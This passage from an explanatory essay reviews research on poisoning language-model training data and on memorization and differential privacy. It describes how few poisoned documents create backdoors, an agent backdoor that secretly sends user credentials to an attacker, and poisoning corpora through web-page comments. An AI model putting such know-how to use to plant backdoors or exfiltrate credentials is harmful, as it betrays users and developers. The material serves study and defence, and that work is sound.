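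"Near-constant" fairly describes these results, but only over the range tested. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the fine-tuning data in which the required number of poisoned examples grows roughly as log log *n*, where *n* is the dataset size, though they warn that other formulas would fit equally well. With natural logarithms, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises log log *n* by about a quarter. The required number also depends on more than the amount of clean data. In one set of GPT-3.5-turbo runs, it ranged from 20 to 90, depending on how far each training step moved the model.

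### Why more clean text may not weaken a backdoor

A likely explanation is that ordinary text never contains the trigger, so it supplies little evidence about what should follow the trigger. A program that learned only by counting, from 250 poisoned documents and a million ordinary ones, would calculate that 250 in 1,000,250 documents turn into gibberish. Adding another 99 million ordinary documents would make that rate about a hundred times smaller. But the program would still calculate that gibberish follows the trigger every time, because it does so in all 250 documents that contain the trigger, however many ordinary documents are added.

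A language model predicts each token from the tokens before it, so its task is closer to the second question. The share that matters for a backdoor would then be the poisoned share of the texts that contain the trigger, which is 100% whatever the size of the corpus.

This remains a hypothesis. Souly and colleagues measured how little the clean data mattered, but their experiments don't show why. A neural network also differs from a counting program because the network stores everything it learns in the same parameters and changes them only slightly at each step. The counting program would link gibberish to the trigger after one document, while the models needed more than 100.

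Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data for the attack to work. In the Pythia runs, the model needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained more of them. This fits their suggestion, because a model takes only one step per batch. They leave the idea for further work. They also suggest that larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples may offset any slight weakening of the attack by the extra clean data.

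Poison that has no trigger behaves differently. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, study how corrupted text lowers a model's general quality. Suppose training on clean data has found the best possible parameters, and that everything varies smoothly. A small poisoned share ε then moves the parameters by a distance proportional to ε. Near the best point, where the slope is zero, the error grows with the square of that distance:

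damage ≈ *C* × ε², where *C* is a constant.

Cutting the poisoned share, ε, tenfold would reduce the damage a hundredfold. When Halder and colleagues trained language models on corrupted data, the damage followed a power of ε, but the power was not a whole number and it changed with model size and training time, so the smooth calculation is too simple for real models. Still, they measured how damage responded to the share, and they needed larger shares than backdoor researchers use.

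Halder and colleagues also solve a simplified model that bears on the missing evidence. It learns many separate quantities, each only from the examples that concern it, and it caps the influence of extreme examples. If every quantity has plenty of clean examples, they outweigh the poison, and for a given cap the added error grows with the square of the poisoned share, ε². If each quantity has only a few clean examples, one poisoned example can overwhelm them. Reducing the poisoned share then corrupts fewer quantities but doesn't reduce the error in each corrupted one, so the added error is proportional to ε.

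They don't test backdoors, but a trigger that never appears in ordinary text looks like the extreme case, a quantity with no clean examples. Whether dilution works would then depend on how much of the clean data concerns the same thing as the poison. Much of the clean data concerns general fluency, and personal data dilute too, but almost none concerns the trigger.

### Trading a smaller share for a stronger trigger

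In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) ask how strong a trigger has to be as the poisoned share shrinks. In their mathematical model, a classifier sorts points into two classes, each forming a bell-shaped cloud. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class's points, shifts each by a distance α (the trigger's strength) in a fixed direction, and gives them the other class's label. The attack succeeds on a new point if the same shift makes the classifier put it in the wrong class.

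A linear classifier gives each direction a fixed weight and adds up the results. While the poison's influence is small, it changes the weight on the trigger's direction by an amount proportional to πα. A new point with the trigger lies α farther along that direction, so the trigger changes the classifier's score by an amount proportional to

πα × α = πα².

To keep the attack equally successful, πα² must stay the same, so α has to grow as 1/√π.

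Seddik and Seddik compare this with a classifier that can also learn a feature, as neural networks do. It has one extra unit, which responds to the square of a point's position along a learned direction. The poison gives this unit a strength proportional to πα², and the unit's response to a point with the trigger is proportional to α². The score changes in proportion to the product, πα⁴, so as π shrinks, α has to grow only as 1/π^(1/4) to keep the change the same size.

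| Classifier | What must stay constant | Trigger strength needed for a share 100 times smaller | Trigger strength needed for a share 10,000 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | πα² | 10 times | 100 times |
| Learns a feature | πα⁴ | about 3.2 times | 10 times |

In tests on artificial data and on data modelled on three sets of images, the fitted curves were close to both predicted power laws. With handwritten digits, a poisoned share of 1% and a trigger of strength 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time against the feature-learning classifier and 15% against the linear one. In both cases accuracy on clean points changed only in proportion to π², so an ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the attack.

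Seddik and Seddik offer this as a mechanism for the near-constant number that Souly and colleagues found, but it explains only part of that result. If the trigger's strength is fixed, πα⁴ stays constant only if π does, so the attacker needs a constant share, as the older assumption had it. To succeed with the same number of poisoned points in a corpus 100 times larger, the attacker would need a trigger about 3.2 times stronger. Souly and colleagues did not strengthen their trigger as the corpora grew. The theory therefore shows why it is easier for an attacker to succeed with a small share, but it does not derive a constant number. Seddik and Seddik also leave training on a finite number of examples to future work. A stronger trigger doesn't always help the attacker either. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) find that success can peak and then decline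 as the trigger used in training gets stronger while the one used later stays the same.

The gap between this theory and the experiments may come from the clean data. In the mathematical model, clean points vary in every direction, including the trigger's, so they do supply evidence against the link that the attacker wants. For the linear classifier and a very small poisoned share, the trigger's influence as a fraction of its maximum is

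*e* / (*e* + 2), where *e* = π × (α/*s*)²

and *s* is the spread of the clean points along the trigger's direction. Take a poisoned share of 0.01%. If the trigger is 10 times as large as the spread, *e* is 0.01 and the trigger has about 0.5% of its maximum influence. If it is 1,000 times as large, *e* is 100 and the influence is about 98% of the maximum. As the spread approaches zero, the influence approaches its maximum for any poisoned share above zero. A corpus in which the trigger never occurs outside the poisoned documents resembles that limit, which fits the idea that ordinary text supplies too little evidence to weaken the backdoor.

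### Where 250 documents are not enough

Clean data can still remove a backdoor, especially when it comes after the poison. When Souly and colleagues kept training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text alone, the backdoor's success rate slowly fell. They also fine-tuned Llama on all the poisoned examples first and then on unrelated clean ones. After 100,000 clean examples, the success rate was close to zero. The same amount of clean data made little difference when they mixed it at random with the poisoned examples.

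The backdoor's strength depends on the order of the training documents as well as the number of poisoned ones, probably because later training overwrites some of the parameters the backdoor relies on, while poisoned examples scattered through the data keep restoring it. An attacker who can't control when a developer uses the poisoned texts can therefore be less confident that 250 will be enough.

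A few well-chosen examples can achieve much of what many unrelated ones would. Souly and colleagues took versions of GPT-3.5-turbo with the language-switching backdoor and trained them to answer German questions in English, which directly opposes the backdoor. Between 50 and 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate sharply, and with 100 or more it fell below 30%. In Pythia, similar training on 2,000 examples brought the rate almost to zero. A small share of the training data can evidently help the defender too, if it targets the right behaviour.

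Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor survives the full training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. They describe earlier findings as inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish backdoors survived such training but that backdoors for harmful requests mostly did not. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors lasted better in larger models, but they had not introduced these backdoors during pretraining.

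The required number also varies widely with the behaviour. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an AI agent (a model that can run commands) to send the user's credentials to an attacker under a certain condition, without mentioning it. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No backdoor formed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, but backdoors became common from about 1,000.

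This also supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues showed that a tiny share can be enough, while here almost half the data was not enough when the number was too low. Success rates showed no steady trend when the runs were grouped by poisoned share. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so *SilentCall* is a weaker test of whether a much larger dataset would protect the model. Chance also had a considerable effect near the boundary between too few poisoned examples and enough, where four runs with the same data and nearly the same final training error had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

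The proportion of poisoned examples still affected how well hidden the backdoor was. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. The clean examples helped train the models to misbehave only when the trigger was present, which is useful to an attacker who wants to avoid detection.

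Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more demanding attack. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to train each model to follow instructions, prefer safe answers and carry out tasks on a computer. The attack succeeded if the finished agent produced the attacker's command when the trigger was present. With 250 poisoned documents, none of the five models ever produced the command. When they poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, a 4-billion-parameter model produced it on 92.7% of prompts with the trigger.

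That highest figure counts a prompt as a success if the model produced the command at least once in 32 tries. The success rate for single tries was 50.9%. Both figures are for the more effective of two kinds of trigger. The other kind succeeded on 10.5% of prompts, or in 1.8% of single tries. Most of the runs with smaller amounts of poison used this weaker kind, and the table shows its results after all the later training, with one run for each row.

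| Model parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Prompts with a success in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0.0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
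| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

Neither the number nor the share of poisoned documents predicts these results well. The same 50,000 documents gave 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in three different models, and in the largest model 2,500 documents did slightly better than 50,000. Hu and colleagues attribute that reversal to noise, which is considerable, since three runs of the largest model at 0.1% ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. The effect of the 2,500 documents is probably real, because the model never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, but with the trigger it did so in only 0.07% of single tries.

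The two experiments used documents of different lengths, so their document counts alone don't establish that a backdoor in an agent needs thousands of times as many documents as one that produces gibberish. At the shares Hu and colleagues report, 250 of their documents contain about 50,000 tokens, while the 250 used by Souly and colleagues contain 420,000. Measured in tokens, Hu and colleagues' batch of 2,500 is the closer match to Souly and colleagues' 250. The behaviours and the later training also differed, so the comparison can't show which of these differences made the attack harder.

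Hu and colleagues show that a number of poisoned samples large enough to produce one behaviour, measured straight after pretraining, may be far too small to produce another in a finished product. They did not test whether the larger number their attack needs stays constant as the corpus grows. If it does, adding clean data still gives a developer no protection.

### Whether poisoned texts reach a real corpus

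In all these experiments, the researchers put the poisoned texts into the training data themselves. An outside attacker, however, has to get them onto web pages and past the developer's filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often an attacker would succeed by posting comments on web pages. To avoid harming real websites, they simulated the attack on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most of the text in several large training corpora.

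They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages. The software that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters for format, language and quality. The chance that a page ends up in the corpus with the poisoned comment is the product of the three figures:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

This is about twice Wikipedia's share (0.067%) of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Graf and colleagues also tested online advertisements and found that these don't get through, because their content doesn't appear in the extracted text.

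At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider feasible. If the attacker instead needed 0.1% of the tokens for a 13-billion-parameter model, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used, the same rate would require about 120 million pages. At this scale, an attack is therefore much more practical if it needs a fixed 250 documents than if it needs a fixed share of the tokens.

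The lower figure probably makes the attack look easier than it is. The estimate counts every page with comments as open to the attacker. The inserted comments also averaged only 37.5 words, so 250 of them would total fewer than 10,000 words, a small fraction of the 420,000 tokens in the successful experiments. Nobody has shown that 250 texts this short are enough. Some developers use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the kind of poison that makes a model produce gibberish, but about two-thirds of the texts that promoted a false or biased claim still did so afterward.

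Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data in which 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the text favoured one company over a competitor. The models came to favour that company. This attack has no secret trigger, and ordinary text may mention both companies, so clean data could provide some evidence against the bias. For a given share of poisoned text, the effect before fine-tuning was roughly the same at every model size, although the larger models had seen many more poisoned tokens. This is closer to the expected result if the share matters, but a direct test would have to keep the number of poisoned texts fixed while the corpus grows.

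After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias and a model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend for their backdoor. When 0.1% of the same 100 billion tokens were poisoned, the more effective trigger still worked after all the later training on 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The fine-tuning conversations may have been more relevant to an open bias than to a hidden trigger, but neither experiment tests that explanation. The largest commercial models have far more parameters than any of these, and it is not yet known which trend they follow.

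## Rare training examples and what one example changes

An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents can write all 250. Most people whose writing or photographs end up in a training set supply only one or a few examples of a kind, and they aren't trying to change the model. The negligible-contribution argument seems stronger for them, because no matching examples reinforce theirs.

One way to test it is to train a model with the example, train another without it, and compare them. Training involves chance, since the starting parameters and the order of the data vary from run to run, so the comparison has to cover many runs. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned it into a memorization score. Let *S* be a set of training examples, each with an input *x* (such as a photograph) and a label *y* (such as "bird"). A training algorithm *A* learns from *S* and produces a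 model *h*. The memorization score of example *i* is

mem(*A*, *S*, *i*) = Pr[*h*(*xᵢ*) = *yᵢ* after training on *S*] − Pr[*h*(*xᵢ*) = *yᵢ* after training on *S* without *i*].

Suppose 90% of the models trained with a photograph of an unusual owl label it correctly, but only 30% of those trained without it do. The photograph's score is the difference, 0.6. Feldman counts a label as memorized if the score exceeds a fixed value, such as 0.5. An ordinary photograph of a sparrow scores close to zero. Its effect is overdetermined, because the model can learn the same thing from thousands of similar photographs.

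Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, applied the same comparison to inputs outside the training set. The influence of training example *i* on a test example *j*, with input *x′ⱼ* and label *y′ⱼ*, is

infl(*A*, *S*, *i*, *j*) = Pr[*h*(*x′ⱼ*) = *y′ⱼ* after training on *S*] − Pr[*h*(*x′ⱼ*) = *y′ⱼ* after training on *S* without *i*].

Both formulas give marginal effects, and the memorization score is an example's influence on itself. Feldman also shows that the average memorization score equals, in expectation, the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. If a model gets 100% of its training examples right and 70% of new ones, removing a training example lowers the model's accuracy on that example by about 30 percentage points on average.

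### The long tail

Gaps of this size were a puzzle in 2019. According to the standard theory, good training should prevent a model from memorizing odd or mislabelled examples, yet the most accurate image classifiers fitted nearly all their training data, including the mislabelled examples. Feldman's explanation, known as the long-tail theory, is that each class contains many kinds of example, most of them rare. Pictures of birds, for instance, show different species, close up, in foliage or against the sky. Many of these kinds appear only once in a dataset.

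A training example may be the only evidence about its kind. If that kind makes up about 1/*n* of all cases, where *n* is the number of training examples, memorizing the example should improve the model's answers on similar cases later. If the kind is far rarer, or the example is an outlier, memorizing it brings almost no benefit. A learning algorithm that has seen only one example of a kind can't distinguish these possibilities, so it has to memorize the useless examples along with the useful ones. When a mislabelled example belongs to a common kind, the algorithm can learn the correct label from the other examples.

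Feldman proves a lower limit on the cost of not memorizing:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of lone examples the model gets wrong).

Here τ is the expected frequency of a kind, given that it appeared exactly once in the data. A kind with frequency α appears exactly once with a probability proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. Averaging α with these weights gives

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

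Feldman works this out for a Zipf distribution, in which the *i*-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 samples, about 17% of the samples are the only one of their kind, and τ is about 0.47/50,000. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and a model that doesn't memorize the lone examples has to guess their labels. It gets nine tenths of them wrong, which adds

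0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47 ≈ 0.07

to its error rate. The best possible model already makes errors about 15% of the time, so refusing to memorize raises the rate to about 22%.

In this example, one sample improves overall accuracy by about a thousandth of a percentage point, so premise 2 is true for overall accuracy. But the same sample may determine how the model handles every later case of its kind. Whether its effect is small depends on which outcome one measures, and someone in a rare group may care much more about the model's accuracy on that group than about its overall accuracy.

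### One photograph in ImageNet

Feldman and Zhang looked for such decisive examples in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Removing examples one at a time would take millions of training runs even for a dataset of 50,000, so they instead trained 2,000 models, each on a random 70% of ImageNet, and compared the models trained with a given photograph to those trained without it. This method, which is related to the Shapley value, averages the photograph's marginal effect over many sets of other examples.

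About 32% of the training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. When Feldman and Zhang removed these images, accuracy on new photographs fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points when they removed the same number at random. The highly memorized images were a mix of unusual pictures, outliers and mislabelled ones, as the theory predicts.

They then searched for pairs in which a training image with a memorization score of at least 0.25 raised the chance of correctly labelling a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 pairs, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set. Of these test images, 1,298 were paired with only one training image. In most pairs, the two photographs looked alike.

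For those 1,298 test images, a single photograph out of more than a million made a substantial difference. For about 97% of the test set, no memorized photograph had an influence that large. Memorization also mattered much less in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with little variety and many examples of each digit. Photographs were influential because the dataset had few others like them, which can't be determined from a photograph's share of the dataset.

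### What counts as remembering a text

These results don't carry over directly to language models. An image classifier is usually trained on the same photographs dozens of times, so removing one photograph removes dozens of exposures. A large language model is trained on most of its pretraining text only once or a few times.

Memorization is also harder to identify in a language model. Researchers often give the model the beginning of a training passage and check whether it continues word for word. But a capable model can sometimes predict the continuation of a passage it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on Wikipedia articles. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens of 7.54% of passages from its training data, and of about 1.84% of comparable passages outside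 that data. Roughly 24% of the apparent memorization was therefore predictable text.

Cooper and colleagues recommend claiming memorization only when a passage is more probable than nearly all matched passages from outside the training data. The matched passages approximate the "without" half of Feldman's formula, in place of a second training run. For 50-token passages from books, the probability thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Training can thus leave a measurable trace of a passage that no user would ever see the model produce. Cooper and colleagues call a memorized passage extractable only if the model will almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

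*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which argues for more research on how training shapes models, concludes from earlier experiments that word-for-word memorization takes considerable repetition. Many apparent cases of memorization after a single exposure are standard templates or common patterns that the model can reconstruct. Predicting which passages a large model will memorize remains an open problem.

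### One passage, seen once

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) measured the effect of a single exposure by training models with and without it. They trained 32 small language models, each with 124 million parameters, on 2.5 billion tokens. The models formed eight groups of four, and those in a group were bitwise identical through the first 199 of 9,536 training steps. At step 200, Speck and Shepard replaced one of the step's 256 rows of text for three of the four models in each group. The new rows differed only in a 194-token passage, which was about a real person, about an invented person, or made of random characters.

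Fifty steps later, in all eight groups, the models that had seen a prose passage predicted it better than the models that had seen the other passage. The advantage was 0.039 nats per token for the invented person and 0.044 for the real one, which means a typical token became about 4% more probable. Over 194 tokens, this makes the whole passage thousands of times more probable, though still far too improbable for the model to produce.

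By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect either advantage. For the invented person, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.025 nats, so the original advantage had almost certainly shrunk. For the real person, it could reliably detect only effects of 0.079 nats or more, so an advantage of 0.044 nats might have survived unnoticed.

The changed row did have a lasting effect on the parameters. At the end of training, the distance between a model with a changed row and its unchanged twin was 44% of the distance between two models with different random starting points. But the twins behaved much alike, and the distance between them was about the same whether the row contained prose or random characters. This resembles Broome's example of a drive that alters where a storm strikes, in which a small act changes the course of events without pushing it in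 any particular direction.

So the negligible-contribution argument held for this passage, at least for what the finished model retained of it. Speck and Shepard tested only one small model size and inserted the passage 2% of the way through training, which left plenty of time for its effect to fade. A passage inserted near the end might give a different result.

### Copies, timing and the size of the corpus

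In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested timing, repetition and dilution together. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, with and without a set of inserted texts. These texts included book passages, biographies, chats and questions from standard tests. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so differences in memorization were unlikely to come from some texts being easier to memorize than others. Together, the copies made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

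The effect of repetition depended on what the researchers measured. The table gives results for models trained on 100 billion tokens. All results except those for the test questions come from the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Copies | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accuracy on questions from three standard tests | Higher than without the copy |
| 4 | Probability of Wikipedia passages | Detectably higher, but no detectable increase in word-for-word recall |
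| 16 | Word-for-word recall of Wikipedia passages | Differences begin to appear |
| 16 | Finding a missing personal detail when the attacker knows most of the biography | Close to 100% accurate |
| 64 | Choosing the right username from ten, given a description of the person | 34% accurate, against 10% by chance |

A single copy was enough to affect some answers, while other effects took 16 copies or more. Attackers who knew only a person's name did much worse than those who had most of the biography.

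When Wei and colleagues increased the corpus from 100 billion to 500 billion tokens, memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies on nearly every measure. They conclude that the risk depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus, and recommend diluting sensitive text with more data. The experiment clearly shows that dilution reduces memorization, but it doesn't establish that only a text's share of the corpus matters. If only the share mattered, five copies in the larger corpus would have the same effect as one in the smaller. The experiment couldn't test this directly because the number of copies increased by factors of four, so no two settings had exactly the same share.

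A larger corpus also puts more text between one copy and the next, giving the model more time to forget. Wei and colleagues tested the effect of timing with six 1-billion-parameter models. When the inserted texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorized more than when they were spread throughout training. Forgetting may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of dilution.

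Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, and a few copies of an example can have a large effect. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) added email addresses and phone numbers to 75,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples, repeating each between 1 and 50 times. They gave the models the text that came before each address or number and checked whether the models produced the address or number. One experiment used the same 50 items at every level of repetition, with Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. The last column gives the average increase for each additional copy since the previous row.

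| Copies of each item | Items recovered | Increase per added copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | – |
| 5 | 36% | 9 points |
| 10 | 90% | 11 points |
| 20 | 95% | 0.5 points |
| 50 | 98% | 0.1 points |

The experiments measured how the effect changed with the number of copies. A developer who tested only single copies could easily have committed the first-increment fallacy. In the main experiment, Llama-3.2-1B revealed 64.4% of the items at 10 copies, while Gemma-3-1B revealed almost none until 20 copies and then 61.7% at 50, so a number of copies that is safe for one model can be unsafe for another.

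### Why sensitive text might dilute when backdoors don't

Wei and colleagues found that making the corpus five times larger weakened memorization, but Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in both small and large corpora. Several explanations for the difference fit the evidence, and researchers have not settled on one.

One difference is that the poisoned documents all teach a single simple rule, whereas a biography or book passage contains many details that a model has to store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimate in *How much do language models memorize?* that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Once a dataset exceeds this capacity, the models store less about individual examples and rely more on general patterns. If the estimate holds for a model with 8 billion parameters, its capacity is about 29 billion bits, or 0.29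 bits per token for a corpus of 100 billion tokens and 0.06 for one of 500 billion. A passage would then have to share this limited capacity with the rest of the corpus, while a rule such as "write gibberish after the trigger" takes up very little of it.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) offers some support for treating a backdoor as a rule. In its experiments, a model instructed to answer only in German wrote the poisoned examples, which were lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The same model without those instructions wrote clean lists for other users. None of the lists contained a German word, but a model fine-tuned on the mixture began answering Michael in German. Without the clean lists, even twenty times as many poisoned ones produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time. Adding clean lists could strengthen the effect rather than dilute it, perhaps because the contrast taught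 the model that the name mattered.

The difference between a rule and a unique text is less sharp than this suggests. Wei and colleagues repeated their texts up to 256 times, and a person's email address is short and simple to learn. They also trained models on many paraphrases of the same biography, and these models could still recall the personal details, so a model can learn a fact without memorizing a fixed string. But they trained the paraphrase models only on 100 billion tokens, which leaves open whether a larger corpus would dilute such facts as it does exact copies.

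A test that records only whether a backdoor works could also hide dilution, because it will miss a loss of strength if the backdoor was much stronger than it needed to be. In the Gemma-2-2B results, for example, if extra data made 50 copies only as effective as 10, recovery would fall from 98% to 90%, and a test with a pass mark of 80% would miss the change. If it made 10 copies only as effective as 2, recovery would fall from 90% to 36% or less, which the same test would catch. Pallakonda and colleagues likewise found that the number of poisoned examples did not determine how strong a backdoor was once it had formed.

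This can't be the whole explanation, because a large loss of strength would also have raised the number of poisoned examples needed, and that number hardly changed in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.

The studies also differ in whether model size changed with the corpus. Wei and colleagues compared corpora at a fixed model size, and confirmed that larger models memorize more from the same number of copies. In the pretraining experiments on backdoors, the model mostly grew with the corpus, which could have offset dilution. But the attack also worked about equally well in the two smaller models when they were trained on 10 to 40 tokens per parameter. In *HUBBLE*, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized less as training went from 12.5 to 62.5 tokens per parameter, a largely overlapping range. Scaling the model with the data therefore probably explains only part of the difference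 in results.

The single-rule explanation seems the most plausible, especially since ordinary text almost never contains the trigger. A direct test would put a backdoor and a private biography into the same corpora, with the same number of copies, and measure both on a continuous scale. Until someone runs that test, developers can't safely assume that a method that dilutes personal data also protects against poisoning, or that dilution is useless for privacy if it fails against backdoors.

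### Training that limits what one example can do

Developers can also make premise 2 true by design. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that the result of a computation hardly depends on any one record. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in a single example, and let *M* be a training procedure that involves chance. In the standard definition, given for instance by Gaboardi, in *Differential Privacy*, a set of lecture slides, *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *R* of possible results,

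Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *R*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) is in *R*] + δ.

The number ε limits how much one example can change the probability of any result, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, adding or removing one example can multiply that probability by at most e^0.1 ≈ 1.105. If a model would reveal a phone number with a probability of one in a million without a person's record, adding the record can raise this to at most 1.105 in a million. Applying the same inequality to both right and wrong answers limits the memorization score to about 0.05.

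The guarantee weakens quickly for groups. To go from a dataset without 250 poisoned documents to one with them, change one document at a time. Each change can multiply a probability by up to e^0.1, so *k* changes can multiply it by up to e^(0.1*k*):

| Examples changed together | Largest possible factor at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.105 |
| 10 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 148 |
| 250 | 72 billion |

This limit is too loose to be useful for 250 documents. If a backdoor had a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing without them, the formula would cap its probability with them at 72, which rules out nothing because no probability can exceed 1. The guarantee can therefore limit each document to a small effect and still allow all 250 together to determine the outcome. Limiting the whole batch to a factor of 1.105 would require an ε of 0.0004 for each document, which is much stronger protection.

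*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) summarizes the two steps that training usually uses to achieve differential privacy. First, the algorithm computes how each example would adjust the model's parameters and shrinks, or "clips", any adjustment larger than a fixed size. It then adds random noise to the combined adjustment, so that any one example's contribution is hard to detect.

Noor and colleagues tested how much each step contributes. With clipping alone, Llama-3.2-1B revealed almost nothing at 10 copies but everything at 50, and Gemma-3-1B revealed more at 50 copies than it did without clipping. With noise added to clipping, at ε = 5, none of the four models revealed any items in 9,600 attempts, even at 50 copies. The formal limit for a group of 50 at that setting is e^250, so the protection in practice was far stronger than the guarantee. A better attack might still succeed.

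### What the guarantee costs

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion parameters, the largest open model at its release to have used differential privacy throughout pretraining. Its guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with ε = 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. This is much looser than ε = 0.1, since one sequence may multiply a probability by up to e², or about 7.4, and the limit on the memorization score rises to 0.76. The guarantee is still strong for secrets that a model would be very unlikely to guess, because seven times a tiny probability is still tiny.

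The limit is considerably weaker for repeated text. Google's researchers sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy separately. For a sequence that appeared seven times, the limit is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. Sinha and colleagues gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples, compared its next 50 tokens with the original text, and detected no memorization. Every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had shown some.

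The private model did worse than Gemma 3, a model of the same size without the guarantee, on nearly every kind of question. The table gives percentages on three standard tests for both models and for GPT-2, a model from 2019.

| Model | Easy science questions (ARC-E) | Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | Trivia (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
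| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

Gemma 3 also has a newer design, so privacy doesn't necessarily account for the whole gap. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) also compared VaultGemma with Gemma 2, which was trained on the same data mixture but has twice as many parameters. They asked the models to write encyclopedia articles and checked each factual claim. On AI topics, 43.2% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, against 49.4% for Gemma 2. On science topics, the figures were 39.5% and 50.3%. VaultGemma did about as well there as GPT-2, which predates the articles.

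The guarantee doesn't extend to data that developers add later. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without differential privacy, it revealed 45.8% of the items that appeared 50 times. With clipping and noise at ε = 5, it revealed none, but its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another was 32.4%, compared with 63.9% with clipping alone. Guessing among the three possible answers would be about as accurate as the model trained with noise. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy fell less, from 86.3% to 73.8%.

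The long-tail theory predicts a loss of this kind, and Feldman expects it to be greatest for rare groups, because the model has few examples to learn from. To test how often a fact has to appear before a privately trained model learns it, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, with 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each pass. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times in each pass, or 900 times in all. Private training limits the influence of rare but useful facts as well as personal details such as phone numbers.

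## Someone else would do it anyway

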